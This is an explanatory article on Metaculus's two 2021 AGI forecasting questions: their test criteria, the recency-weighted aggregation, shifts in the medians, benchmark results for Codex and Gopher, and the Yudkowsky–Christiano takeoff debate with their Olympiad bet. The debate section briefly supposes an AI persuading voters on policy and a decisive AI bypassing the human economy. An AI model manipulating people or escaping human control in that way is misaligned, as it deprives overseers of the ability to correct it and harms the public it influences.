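# Metaculus forecasts of artificial general intelligence in 2021

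## The two AGI questions and how Metaculus combined forecasts

Metaculus is a public website where registered users forecast future events, such as elections, epidemics and advances in technology. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. Users submit probabilities, which the site combines into one forecast, and each user is later scored against the outcome. In a prediction market, by contrast, users buy and sell contracts whose price represents a probability. Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when the question ends and with what answer.

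Two Metaculus questions ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The term has no settled definition, but it usually means a machine that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Writers who cited a Metaculus date for AGI in 2021 were normally quoting the community median for one of these questions, the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The meaning of that date depends on the tests the question uses to define AGI and on how Metaculus combined the individual forecasts.

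A user named Anthony, presumably Aguirre, posted the first question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), on 18 January 2020. It is Metaculus question 3479, called the "weak question" here. The "strong question", number 5121, is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), which has harder tests and opened on 23 August 2020. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, probably wrote it. Users who thought the weak question's tests were too far from AGI had been commenting on a draft question of his.

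### The weak question's tests

The weak question sets four tests for a single system and describes them all as easy for a typical college-educated person, according to the text reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020).

The first is a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. The standard is set by the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that reserved the medal for a program able to fool the judges in written conversation. No program ever won it, and the contest lapsed after 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021, attracted five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous". The weak question requires only a test of the same type, so it could remain open without the prize, but the only body that might have defined that type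 was gone.

The second test is a score of at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense. For example, in "The trophy will not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy.

For the third, the system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include other mathematics problems but fewer than ten SAT exams. Some accounts give the threshold as a score instead, such as "600+" in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That score is consistent with the question, which uses the percentile as its criterion but mentions that 600 matched the 75th percentile in 2016.

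The last test is an old Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The system must learn it from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game gives rewards so rarely that blind trial and error makes almost no progress. Programs had explored it before 2021, but with vastly more practice. At least one regular forecaster thought that without this test the question would have had little to do with AGI.

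The system must also be "unified". It should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialised programs in one wrapper. The question resolves on a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers, and in disputed cases the question's author and two AI experts vote. The answer is the date on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes later.

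### The strong question's tests

The strong question drops the typical college graduate and asks for things that at least some humans can do. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on a prediction-market site, lists its four tests:

- A two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which participants may exchange text, images and audio files, and the judges try hard to expose the machine with difficult questions.
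- Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use whatever robotic hardware suits the job.
- At least 75% accuracy on every task, and 90% on average, in the question set of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. This is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.
- At least 90% on the interview-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark that Hendrycks also helped to create. The system gets one attempt per problem, and under the benchmark's "strict" measure its program must pass every test case.

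This question also requires a unified system. The panel of the author and two experts has a larger role here, since its majority vote can resolve the question even if there is no dispute.

### Why a "weakly general" system might not replace a worker

None of the weak question's tests resembles a job. A system could hold a short written conversation, solve school mathematics problems, work out what pronouns refer to and explore a video game, yet be unable to keep a project going for three weeks or notice that a client had changed the brief. The criteria also don't cover the system's cost or its effect on the economy. Forecasters pointed out that these criteria were much less demanding than those for "transformative AI", the term that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used for AI whose effects would rival those of the industrial revolution.

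*Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* called the task easier than full human-level intelligence, but argued that success in such different domains would still take impressive general ability. That inference depends heavily on the system being "unified". A system that learns the game and does the exam with the same machinery can probably learn many other things too. The inference is much weaker if a language model merely calls a separate game-playing program, and the text leaves the panel to decide which systems count as unified.

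A useful AI could also fail the tests. A model that has read much of the web has quite possibly seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it. A developer with a valuable product has little reason to spend a month on Montezuma's Revenge. The strong question similarly requires an AI to assemble a model Ferrari, which an AI accountant has no need to do. It also accepts a single successful demonstration for both the Turing test and the assembly, while an employer would want success nearly every time. So neither date is a clear early or late bound on when AI could do most people's work.

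### Changes to the wording

The strong question's text must have changed since the question opened in August 2020. Its criteria now include MMLU and APPS, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020 and May 2021, so someone added both after forecasting had begun, and added the APPS clause no earlier than May 2021. The criteria also mention a "circa-2021" model car, which suggests an edit in that year and not much later. The title changed too. The web address of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* still contains the words "artificial general intelligence system" and "publicly known of", which are not in the current title.

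Barnett contributed to the clarifications. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 essay, reports that "the AGI question" on Metaculus was too ambiguous to resolve and that Barnett proposed ways to fix this. The essay probably means the strong question, since it refers elsewhere to "a weak-AGI question". Some sentences in the current criteria look like clarifications of this kind, such as the one that distinguishes a single attempt on APPS from the best of several, but it is uncertain whether Barnett drafted them.

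Barnett later wrote a separate question about the Turing test alone, and its definitions illustrate how much the phrase "adversarial Turing test" leaves open. The test must last at least two hours. The judges and the humans competing against the machine must all have expert knowledge of how current AI fails. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human competitors. With five competitors, half the judges need to rate it more human than only one of them. A forecaster who pictured a machine that no judge could tell from a person would have given a later date.

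The weak question's tests appear to have stayed the same, since the February 2021 description on Astral Codex Ten matches the four tests in the reproduced text. But the term they defined changed from "an artificial general intelligence" in an earlier version to just "AI system" in the later text.

An edit to a question can move the median even when nobody has learned anything new about AI. For example, a forecaster might expect a capable chatbot and programmer by 2045 but a capable robot only by 2055. If an edit adds a robotics test, this person's forecast should move ten years later. Other forecasters will never see the new wording, so their answers to the old question stay in the pool with answers to the new one. Some forecast from the title and may not read the criteria, though how many do so is unknown. Under its current policy, Metaculus weighs fairness to forecasters before it clarifies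 an open question, and prefers to do so early in a question's life or when the change adds detail without altering the meaning much. Adding a programming benchmark to the strong question nine months or more after it opened looks like a larger change than that, unless the criteria already had a looser clause about programming. The strong question's medians from before and after the edit are therefore not strictly comparable, and the weak question gives the safer series for 2021.

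### From individual forecasts to a community median

A forecast on a date question is a probability distribution over all possible dates. Users adjust a bell-like curve, a logistic distribution, with sliders, and can combine up to five curves, each with its own weight. Someone who thinks that AGI will come either soon or after a long stall can make a forecast with two peaks. Forecasts can also include probability beyond the end of the scale. In one later reading of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), 1.5% of the probability was after the year 2200.

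To combine the curves, the site took the latest standing forecast of each user and ranked these forecasts from the oldest, n = 1, to the newest, n = N. It gave the nth forecast a weight proportional to e^√n and averaged the curves with those weights. If F_n(t) is the probability that user n gives to the event happening by date t, the community's probability is

F(t) = Σ e^√n · F_n(t) / Σ e^√n.

The community median is the date at which F(t) reaches 50%, and the interquartile range runs from the date it reaches 25% to the date it reaches 75%. For the weak question in February 2021, the median was 2036 and the range was 2029 to 2059, so the combined curve had a long tail on the late side. The range can be wide either because each user is unsure or because confident users disagree, so it is not a margin of error around the median.

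Metaculus also computed a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. According to Metaculus staff, it weights users by past performance and then pushes the result towards the extremes to correct for known biases. Most of the dates that circulated in public came from the simpler community forecast.

In a simplified, invented example, three users each spread their probability evenly over a range of years. Ann forecasts first and chooses 2030 to 2050, Ben follows with 2040 to 2080, and Cara is last with 2050 to 2090. Their weights, e^√1, e^√2 and e^√3, are 2.72, 4.11 and 5.65, or 22%, 33% and 45% of the total. By 2060, Ann's probability has reached 100%, Ben's 50% and Cara's 25%. The weighted average is 0.22 × 100% + 0.33 × 50% + 0.45 × 25%, or about 50%, so the community median is 2060.

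Suppose Ann submits the same forecast again. Or suppose Ann doesn't return, and a fourth user, Dan, joins with a span of 2030 to 2040.

| Situation | Weights | 25% | Median | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann 22%, Ben 33%, Cara 45% | 2047 | 2060 | 2073 |
| Ann resubmits an unchanged forecast | Ben 22%, Cara 33%, Ann 45% | 2041 | 2050 | 2068 |
| Dan joins instead | Ann 14%, Ben 21%, Cara 28%, Dan 37% | 2036 | 2045 | 2065 |

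The median falls by ten years in the second row and by fifteen in the third, although the first three users have not changed their minds in either case. This is a composition effect, a change that comes from who is forecasting.

Shifts on a real question are smaller because each forecast is one among hundreds, but recent forecasts still dominate. On a question with 400 forecasters, the newest forecast carries about 2.6% of the weight, ten times what it would carry if all forecasts counted equally, and the newest 39 together carry about 65%. A forecast's weight depends on its place in the order of forecasts, not on its age in days. An old forecast therefore keeps its full weight until others arrive, and loses it quickly if many arrive at once.

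Users had little reason to reaffirm old forecasts. Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions*, which introduced a button for resubmitting an unchanged forecast, notes that doing so benefits only the aggregate and doesn't affect the user's own score. A user who settled on a date in 2020 and still believed it a year later could reasonably do nothing, and their forecast would lose weight as others arrived. A wave of newcomers, like the one in April 2022, can therefore outweigh everyone who came before. If 39 new users join a question that already has 361, the newcomers' forecasts get 65% of the weight.

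## How the medians moved during 2021

Between November 2020 and October 2021, the weak question's median moved from 2032 to 2047. The strong question's median probably moved later too, though there is less evidence for this. Accounts that call 2021 a stable year for the Metaculus forecasts therefore need some qualification. Most of the dated values are approximate because they come from people who looked back at the site's graphs in 2022 or 2023.

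### The dated values

In February 2021, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* gave a median of 2036 for the weak question. Several other values were reported later, in comments on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a forum post about a sudden fall in the median in April 2022. Commenter Greg Colbourn gave a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 by October 2021. A second commenter gave 2032 for November 2020. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), from the same blog as the February post, gives 2033 for an unspecified date in 2020 and describes the median as "drifting around the 2040s" for about a year before April 2022.

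The Decoder's news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives a median for the weak question of 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had forecast, and of October 2042 a year before the article. The article is undated but mentions GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, so the October 2042 median should date from spring 2022. Leong's description of the April 2022 median of 2036 as a fall of six years supports this. For the strong question, The Decoder gives a median of mid-2057 a year before the article, which is the closest dated value to the end of 2021.

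| Date | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 (The Decoder) | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 (comment on Leong) | Opened on 23 August; no dated value |
| November 2020 | 2032 (comment on Leong) | No dated value |
| February 2021 | 2036 (*Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*) | No dated value |
| June to September 2021 | No dated value | No dated value |
| October 2021 | 2047 (comment on Leong) | No dated value |
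| November and December 2021 | No dated value | No dated value |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | 2042 (The Decoder) | Mid-2057 (The Decoder) |

A plot in the comments on Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) helps a little with the gaps in the strong column. A user called Gabe M plotted the strong question's history and fitted a straight line to it. The predicted year on this line falls by 5.5 years for every calendar year and equals the current date at 2025.77. The line therefore gives a prediction of 2052 at the start of 2021 and mid-2046 at the end.

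The pseudonymous writer gwern, replying to the plot, described the actual series as an inverted V that was "drifting up for all of 2021" and then fell steeply. A straight line fitted to an inverted V runs above the data at both ends and below them in the middle. So the strong median was probably somewhat earlier than 2052 at the start of 2021 and well after 2046 at the end, perhaps in the later 2050s, since it was 2057 a few months later. These estimates are inferred from a fitted line and could be off by several years.

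The word "stable" is still partly defensible. If the weak median was in the 2040s for about a year before April 2022, most of its rise came early in 2021 and it then levelled off. Colbourn also chose the lowest and highest points on the graph, which exaggerates how much the median usually moved.

The rise was also modest compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In February 2021 the interquartile range was 2029 to 2059, and the community gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within a few years and a 10% chance of taking more than a century. By interpolation, the February forecast gave AGI a 62% chance of arriving by 2047, and the October forecast gave it 50%. Because the cumulative probability in the February forecast rose slowly after the median, by only 25 percentage points in 23 years, this 12-point drop moved the median 11 years later.

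### The claim that AGI was 50 years away

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has helped to spread a much more dramatic history. A caption in its *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that the mean estimate on Metaculus fell from 50 years to five over four years, which would date the 50-year estimate to about 2021. The main text, which discusses the strong question, instead gives a median of 50 years "as recently as 2020". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), repeats the fall from 50 years to five for the weak and strong criteria together.

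This can't be right for the weak question. Its latest known median, in early 2020, was 2050, or 30 years away. By February 2021 the median was 15 years away. For the strong question, a median 50 years away in late 2020 would have been about 2070, but the fitted line was then near 2053, a little over 30 years away, and the data were probably below it.

The number may have come from a slide in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), by the investment firm ARK Invest. The slide uses Metaculus data to show the expected wait for AGI shrinking from 80 years to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8. The 80 is from before OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. ARK's benchmark is recognisably the strong question's, with its two-hour Turing test and model car, but according to a note, some values are estimates derived from forecasts for a weaker benchmark. The 80 must be one of these estimates, because the strong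 question opened three months after GPT-3 was announced. The 50 seems to date from just after the announcement and may also be an estimate. If so, ARK derived it from forecasts on the weak question, and it was never the Metaculus community's median for either question. It is unclear whether 80,000 Hours took the number from ARK.

The word "mean" in the caption could also explain the figure of 50 years, because a long late tail pulls a mean far above the median. In the weak question's February 2021 forecast, for example, the median wait was 15 years, but the mean comes to about 35 years if the probability is spread evenly within each known band (2021 to 2029, 2029 to 2036, 2036 to 2059, 2059 to 2121, and 2121 to 2200). A mean of 50 years on the strong question in early 2021 is therefore quite possible, but comparing it with a later median of five years would be misleading. If "50 years" is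 read as the community median in 2021, it is probably wrong by well over a decade.

### What the passage of time explains

Some drift towards later dates is what a sensible forecaster should produce when nothing happens. Suppose that AGI has the same chance p of arriving in every year. The median wait, m years, is then the solution of

(1 − p)^m = 1/2.

After each year without AGI, the forecaster still assigns the same p, so the median wait is still m years and the median date moves one year later.

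In February 2021 the weak median was about 15 years away, which corresponds to a yearly chance of AGI (p) of 4.5%. Eight uneventful months would have moved the median from 2036 to about late 2036. In October it was about 26 years away, which corresponds to a p of 2.6%. A forecaster whose own median moved that far would have had to cut p by about two fifths.

The actual February curve gives much the same answer as the simplified assumption of a constant chance. It gave 25% to the eight years before 2029, or about 2 percentage points for eight months. Removing those points and scaling the rest back up to 100% moves the median to where the old curve reached 51%, about a year later. Even this probably overstates the effect on Metaculus, because a user's curve stays the same until the user updates it. Something else must account for at least ten of the eleven years.

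### Other causes of the rise

Colbourn suggested that the median had risen because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. The timing fits only part of the rise. GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 after 15 months, and on that schedule GPT-4 would have been due in August 2021. It had not appeared by October, when the median was at its highest. But the median had already risen from 2032 to 2036 by February, too early for anyone to think GPT-4 was late.

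A hypothetical forecaster can illustrate how much the absence of GPT-4 might have mattered. This forecaster gives even odds to two views: a fast one, on which scaling up language models leads to AGI by 2047 with 90% probability, and a slow one, on which the probability is 34%. The average is 62%, as in the community's February curve. To come down to 50%, the forecaster has to lower the fast view's share from 50% to about 29%, which requires eight months without GPT-4 to be 2.5 times as likely on the slow view as on the fast one. If such a gap were certain on the slow view, GPT-4 would need a 60% chance of appearing by October on the fast view. Some people may have expected that. The effect would still have had to outweigh everything else that happened in AI that year, and gwern recalled 2021 as full of research that supported scaling.

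New forecasters could have moved the median without any such reasoning. Basil Halperin, another commenter on Leong, asked whether the median fell in April 2022 because existing users changed their minds or because new users joined, and the same question applies to the rise. The weak question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020 and 284 by March 2022, so more than 90% of them joined in between.

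Because Metaculus gave so much weight to recent forecasts, a few new forecasters could move the median by years. On a question with 284 forecasters, seven newcomers who each put all their probability after 2047 could move the February median from 2036 to 2047. If each newcomer instead gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2047, it would take thirteen. The pool of forecasters was presumably smaller in 2021, so the same shift would have taken even fewer newcomers.

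It is less clear why newcomers in 2021 would have favoured later dates. The low medians of late 2020 may have come from enthusiasts who arrived just after GPT-3, with a broader group following them. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* showed the question to a large readership just before the median settled in the 2040s. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require the individual forecasts, sorted by when each user first joined.

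The same arithmetic makes the median noisy, since a few chance arrivals can shift it by years. Noise could well explain why the median peaked at 2047 rather than at a more typical value in the early 2040s. It does not explain the higher level well, because random arrivals should have moved the median back towards the mid-2030s at some point, and there is no sign that they did before April 2022.

Edits to the criteria may have contributed to the drift in the strong question's median, but the weak question's tests seem to have stayed the same. Both medians moved in the same direction, which suggests a common cause. New forecasters are the most likely explanation for the size of the weak question's move, since only a few would have been needed to cause it. Those forecasters, or returning ones, may have chosen their dates partly because GPT-4 had not been released.

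### Codex and the programming test

The year's releases could have pushed the dates the other way. In July 2021, OpenAI described Codex, a model that writes computer programs from English descriptions, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took models of the GPT-3 family with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. An early version already powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. On 10 August, OpenAI opened an improved version to selected developers through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model.

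Chen and colleagues wrote 164 new programming problems for their main test, HumanEval, so that the model could not have seen the answers. Each problem gives the start of a function and a description of what it should do, and a solution counts only if it passes automatic tests. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced a working solution for about 70%.

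Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, the much harder benchmark that the strong question uses. Codex solved 0.14% of the interview-level problems at the first attempt, while the question requires 90%. Allowing a thousand attempts per problem raised the figure to only 3.7%. Codex therefore showed almost no progress towards the strong question's criterion, even though someone who read the HumanEval results could reasonably have concluded that machine programming had arrived.

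### Gopher and the knowledge test

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published Gopher on 8 December 2021, a language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) reported that Gopher beat the best previous language model results on 100 of 124 tasks. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and factual knowledge, and smaller in mathematics and logical reasoning.

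Gopher averaged 60.0% on MMLU, the strong question's knowledge test, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. Gopher was still 30 points short of the required average, and much further behind in its worst subjects. In abstract algebra it scored 25%, the expected result of guessing among four options.

Still, the average score had risen quickly, by 16 points in the year and a half since GPT-3. At that rate, a model would average 90% in late 2024, decades before the strong median. This extrapolation is crude, because the last points on a test are often the hardest and the subject minimum might take longer to reach than the average. But it suggests that the knowledge test wasn't keeping the strong question's date in the 2050s. A system must pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever is passed last. A forecaster who thought robotic assembly would take until 2055 had little reason to revise the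 date because of Codex or Gopher, neither of which could process images or control a robot. The same applies to the video game in the weak question.

### Whether the forecasts reacted

No reaction to Codex can be measured on either question. On the weak question, the nearest dated medians before and after Codex are 2036 in February and 2047 in October, and neither was recorded within weeks of the paper or the API. The later median in October makes it unlikely that Codex brought the date forward by much for long, but these values would not show a fall of two or three years in July that newcomers reversed by September. The strong question has no dated values from 2021, and its general drift towards later dates, as gwern read it from the plot, does not suggest a lasting response to Codex either.

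The weak medians nearest in time to Gopher are 2047, in October 2021, and 2042, the following spring. The five-year fall is in the expected direction, but the readings are about five months apart, and a change of that size could be noise from a few newcomers.

For the strong question, Gwern placed the tip of the inverted V at about December 2021, the month Gopher was published, and wondered what could have caused a turn then, without mentioning Gopher. Another commenter on Chris_Leong's post, dsj, replied that the series was too noisy to fix the turn to a particular month. Some dates forecast in early 2022 were even later than those forecast in late 2021, which would be odd if Gopher had changed forecasters' minds in December.

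## Metaculus and the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate of late 2021

While the weak question's median was moving towards its peak of 2047, two prominent writers on AI risk were arguing about takeoff, the transition from AI with modest economic effects to AI that transforms the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Paul Christiano, previously at OpenAI, ran the Alignment Research Center. They argued in a chat room between September and November 2021. Other participants came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI began publishing the logs, almost unedited, in November 2021. Its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the final logs, which came out on 28 February.

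A view on takeoff is separate from a timeline. Someone who expects AGI in 2047 may think that economic growth will build up for a decade beforehand, or that little will change until a few weeks before. We therefore can't infer from the medians of the two AGI questions whether the Metaculus community agreed with Yudkowsky or Christiano.

### Where the debate mentions Metaculus

Metaculus comes up once in the four logs of the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. No one mentions it in their first exchange, on 14 and 15 September, in the discussion on 20 and 21 September, when Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy joined them, or in the log that runs from 19 October to 27 November.

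The only mention of Metaculus dates from 22 or 23 September. Christiano was willing to bet against superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, on questions about machine learning, but he did not know whether any of them had made public forecasts about it. Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute replied with a link to the Metaculus AI tournament, which had some. Yudkowsky answered that it was too early for bets because he and Christiano had not yet worked out where they disagreed. Nobody picked a question from the tournament.

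Readers made more use of Metaculus in their comments after publication. In the log of 20 and 21 September, Yudkowsky recalls superforecasters giving DeepMind's AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, which it did in March 2016. A commenter objected that Metaculus had put the chance at 64%, and the rival site Good Judgment Open at 65% on the day before the first game. Another comment cited a Metaculus question as evidence that AlphaGo's earlier win over the European champion, announced in January 2016, had surprised forecasters. It added that the question covered only 2016, so a low forecast did not mean people thought the milestone was decades away.

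Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as an example of how AI progress surprises people. The 64% weakens his account of what forecasters believed in March, but it doesn't show that they had anticipated AlphaGo, since by then they knew about the European match.

None of these mentions is about the weak or the strong question. Metaculus played only a minor part in the debate, and Yudkowsky's better-known remarks about its AGI forecasts are from 2022.

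### Continuous progress or an abrupt start

Christiano argued that a technology improves in small steps when many people are already working on it, because they have taken the easy gains. He thought large jumps happen mostly in fields where few people were trying. AI that could transform the economy would be worth an enormous amount of money, so many people would work on it. He therefore expected it to come from a crowded industry, with total spending on the order of $10 trillion, and to follow slightly worse systems that were already valuable.

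Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. If some system could reach superintelligence in a day, he argued, then a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. He imagined AI's output doubling every year while people did most of the research, then in six months and then in three as AI took over, which is "slow" only compared with what Yudkowsky expected.

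Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence has a core that starts working once enough of its parts are in place. One of his analogies was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron yields 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each yields 1.001, only 0.2% more, the reaction grows to about 22,000 times its original size. Continuous improvement in a design can thus abruptly change what it does.

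Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but nothing like 10% of the human effect on the world. Evolution added relatively few genes and produced a species that could do nuclear physics in addition to chipping handaxes. He also argued that this change would have come with little warning. For nearly all of prehistory, an investor who wanted faster animals would have put money into cheetahs, because humans became faster than cheetahs only when they built vehicles.

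Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make each AI system as useful as they can. Useful abilities should therefore appear early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky accepted this difference but said it gave no positive reason to expect a smooth path. I think he is right that the reply only weakens the analogy. Christiano's argument about crowded industries is stronger, and it does not depend on the comparison with apes.

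The disagreement is then about AI that can speed up AI research. Christiano expected a mediocre version to appear years before the dangerous one and to attract heavy investment. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to take over such work would probably arrive when the world was about to end or had already ended.

Past cases did not settle this. Christiano and colleagues spent some time on Go. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about six years ahead of the earlier trend, then revised this to about ten, a large jump. But very few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind did, so his view allowed for a jump there. Yudkowsky answered that AGI might also come from a neglected area of a rich field.

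On 3 November, Yudkowsky posted a paper on EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. He suggested that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of current AI. The writer gwern then estimated that an earlier system would have needed about four times as much play to match it. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was roughly on trend. DeepMind published similar work almost immediately. In the same log, on 26 November, Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point", a little credit for the better prediction, though both agreed that the size of the gain was still uncertain.

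EfficientZero is also relevant to the weak question, which gives a system 100 hours to learn Montezuma's Revenge. EfficientZero's two hours is far below that limit, but Christiano described the games in this benchmark as easy to explore, and Montezuma's Revenge is hard for machines because it is difficult to explore. The result therefore gave forecasters only a modest reason to predict an earlier date.

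### World output as a test of takeoff

Christiano had proposed a measurable test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the 3–4% a year that Christiano cited for the recent past, doubling takes about 20 years.

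This test is the clearest link between the debate and Metaculus, which already had a question on it. In February 2021 forecasters leaned towards yes, the answer Christiano expected. Their forecast concerned only the order in which two periods of growth would come, not the date of AGI.

Yudkowsky was very confident that the answer was no, but he also thought output was a bad thing to measure. World output adds up so many activities, with so many bottlenecks between them, that an advance in one hardly changes the total. Regulation holds back much of the rest. He said developers could already design a vaccine in a day but would then spend years getting permission to sell it. A car that drives itself in 99% of situations is worth almost nothing if the law and the roads require the other 1%. He therefore expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI was powerful enough to bypass the human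 economy. On this view, ordinary growth is not evidence that dangerous AI is far away.

He also thought a yes answer could be misleading. An AI might persuade voters to open borders and permit more housing, and those policies could double output in four years without making the later arrival of AGI any safer.

Cotra and Christiano answered that AI could bring large gains in industries with less regulation and no direct contact with consumers, such as chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Christiano expected computing hardware, software and the associated research to make up 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. This is a good reply to the examples of housing and medicine, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's belief that the decisive system would arrive before the less regulated industries had time to grow.

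The Metaculus question is also weak because, if Yudkowsky is right, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts by the time the answer is clear. A user who wants points can therefore forecast as though the world will survive to resolve the question, which favours yes. When Christiano proposed a bet on 10% growth in a year, he noticed the same problem, that Yudkowsky could not win it "until doom". It is unknown how many Metaculus users reasoned this way, but the lean towards yes is weaker evidence than a similar lean on an ordinary economic question.

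### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted bets because Yudkowsky kept saying that people who reasoned like Christiano were taken by surprise. Christiano thought that if this was true, Yudkowsky should be able to name a future surprise. He offered to bet on almost any quantity, including benchmark scores, wages and the revenue of language models.

The difficulty was that they seldom disagreed about the next few years. Both would start from existing trends, and Yudkowsky did not claim to know which trend would break. On Codex, for instance, Christiano expected revenue to reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have little right to be surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. A forecast that broad is hard to refute with one result, but an ordinary result also gives it little support.

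They came closer to a bet on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before AI-driven growth in world output reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the world ended within five years and 65% if it ended later. He thought a proof before rapid growth would fit his view better than Christiano's. They never agreed on terms, and on 24 September Christiano said such a proof would not surprise him much, so even an early one would have been little evidence for one view over the other.

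### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement they could bet on in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), following an exchange in November 2021. Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% that an AI would have the technical ability to win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano gave a probability of 8% that an AI would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, counting only AIs that were built before the contest and kept to the time limits.

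Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of these contests. That was closer to his real intuition that machines would fail at the hardest problems, especially the unusual ones. A gold medal depends more on luck, because in some years solving four of the six problems is enough, and a program would have four chances to get a set that suited it.

No money was at stake. The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men had given to the actual outcome:

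- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

By this arithmetic, an observer who had trusted both equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold. Christiano withdrew his advice to update this way because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

Their numbers were also low compared with other people's. A commenter believed that most deep-learning researchers would go above 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet. In a Manifold prediction market on the bet, one trader brought the probability down from 58% to 40% and still considered the trade a good deal. The market was new and used play money, but even 40% is five times Christiano's figure.

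Metaculus had opened its own Olympiad question in March 2021, months before the two men discussed theirs. Metaculus forecasters predicted when an AI would win a gold medal, while the bet was about whether one would do so by the end of 2025, and the two used different criteria for what counted. The Metaculus median is a date, so it can't be compared directly with the probabilities of 8% and 16%. A fair comparison would need the probability the community gave to a gold medal before the end of 2025, and even that would refer to a somewhat different achievement.

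In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-level score at that year's Olympiad, with a system that solved five of the six problems. One commenter on Christiano's post doubted at first that OpenAI's announcement met the standards of the bet. But the Manifold market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won the bit.

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds and the second multiplies them by 2.3, so he expected to learn something. But he called the bet mostly a brute test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and theorem proving had attracted little investment, so the result would be weak evidence about whether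 progress is continuous in crowded and profitable fields.

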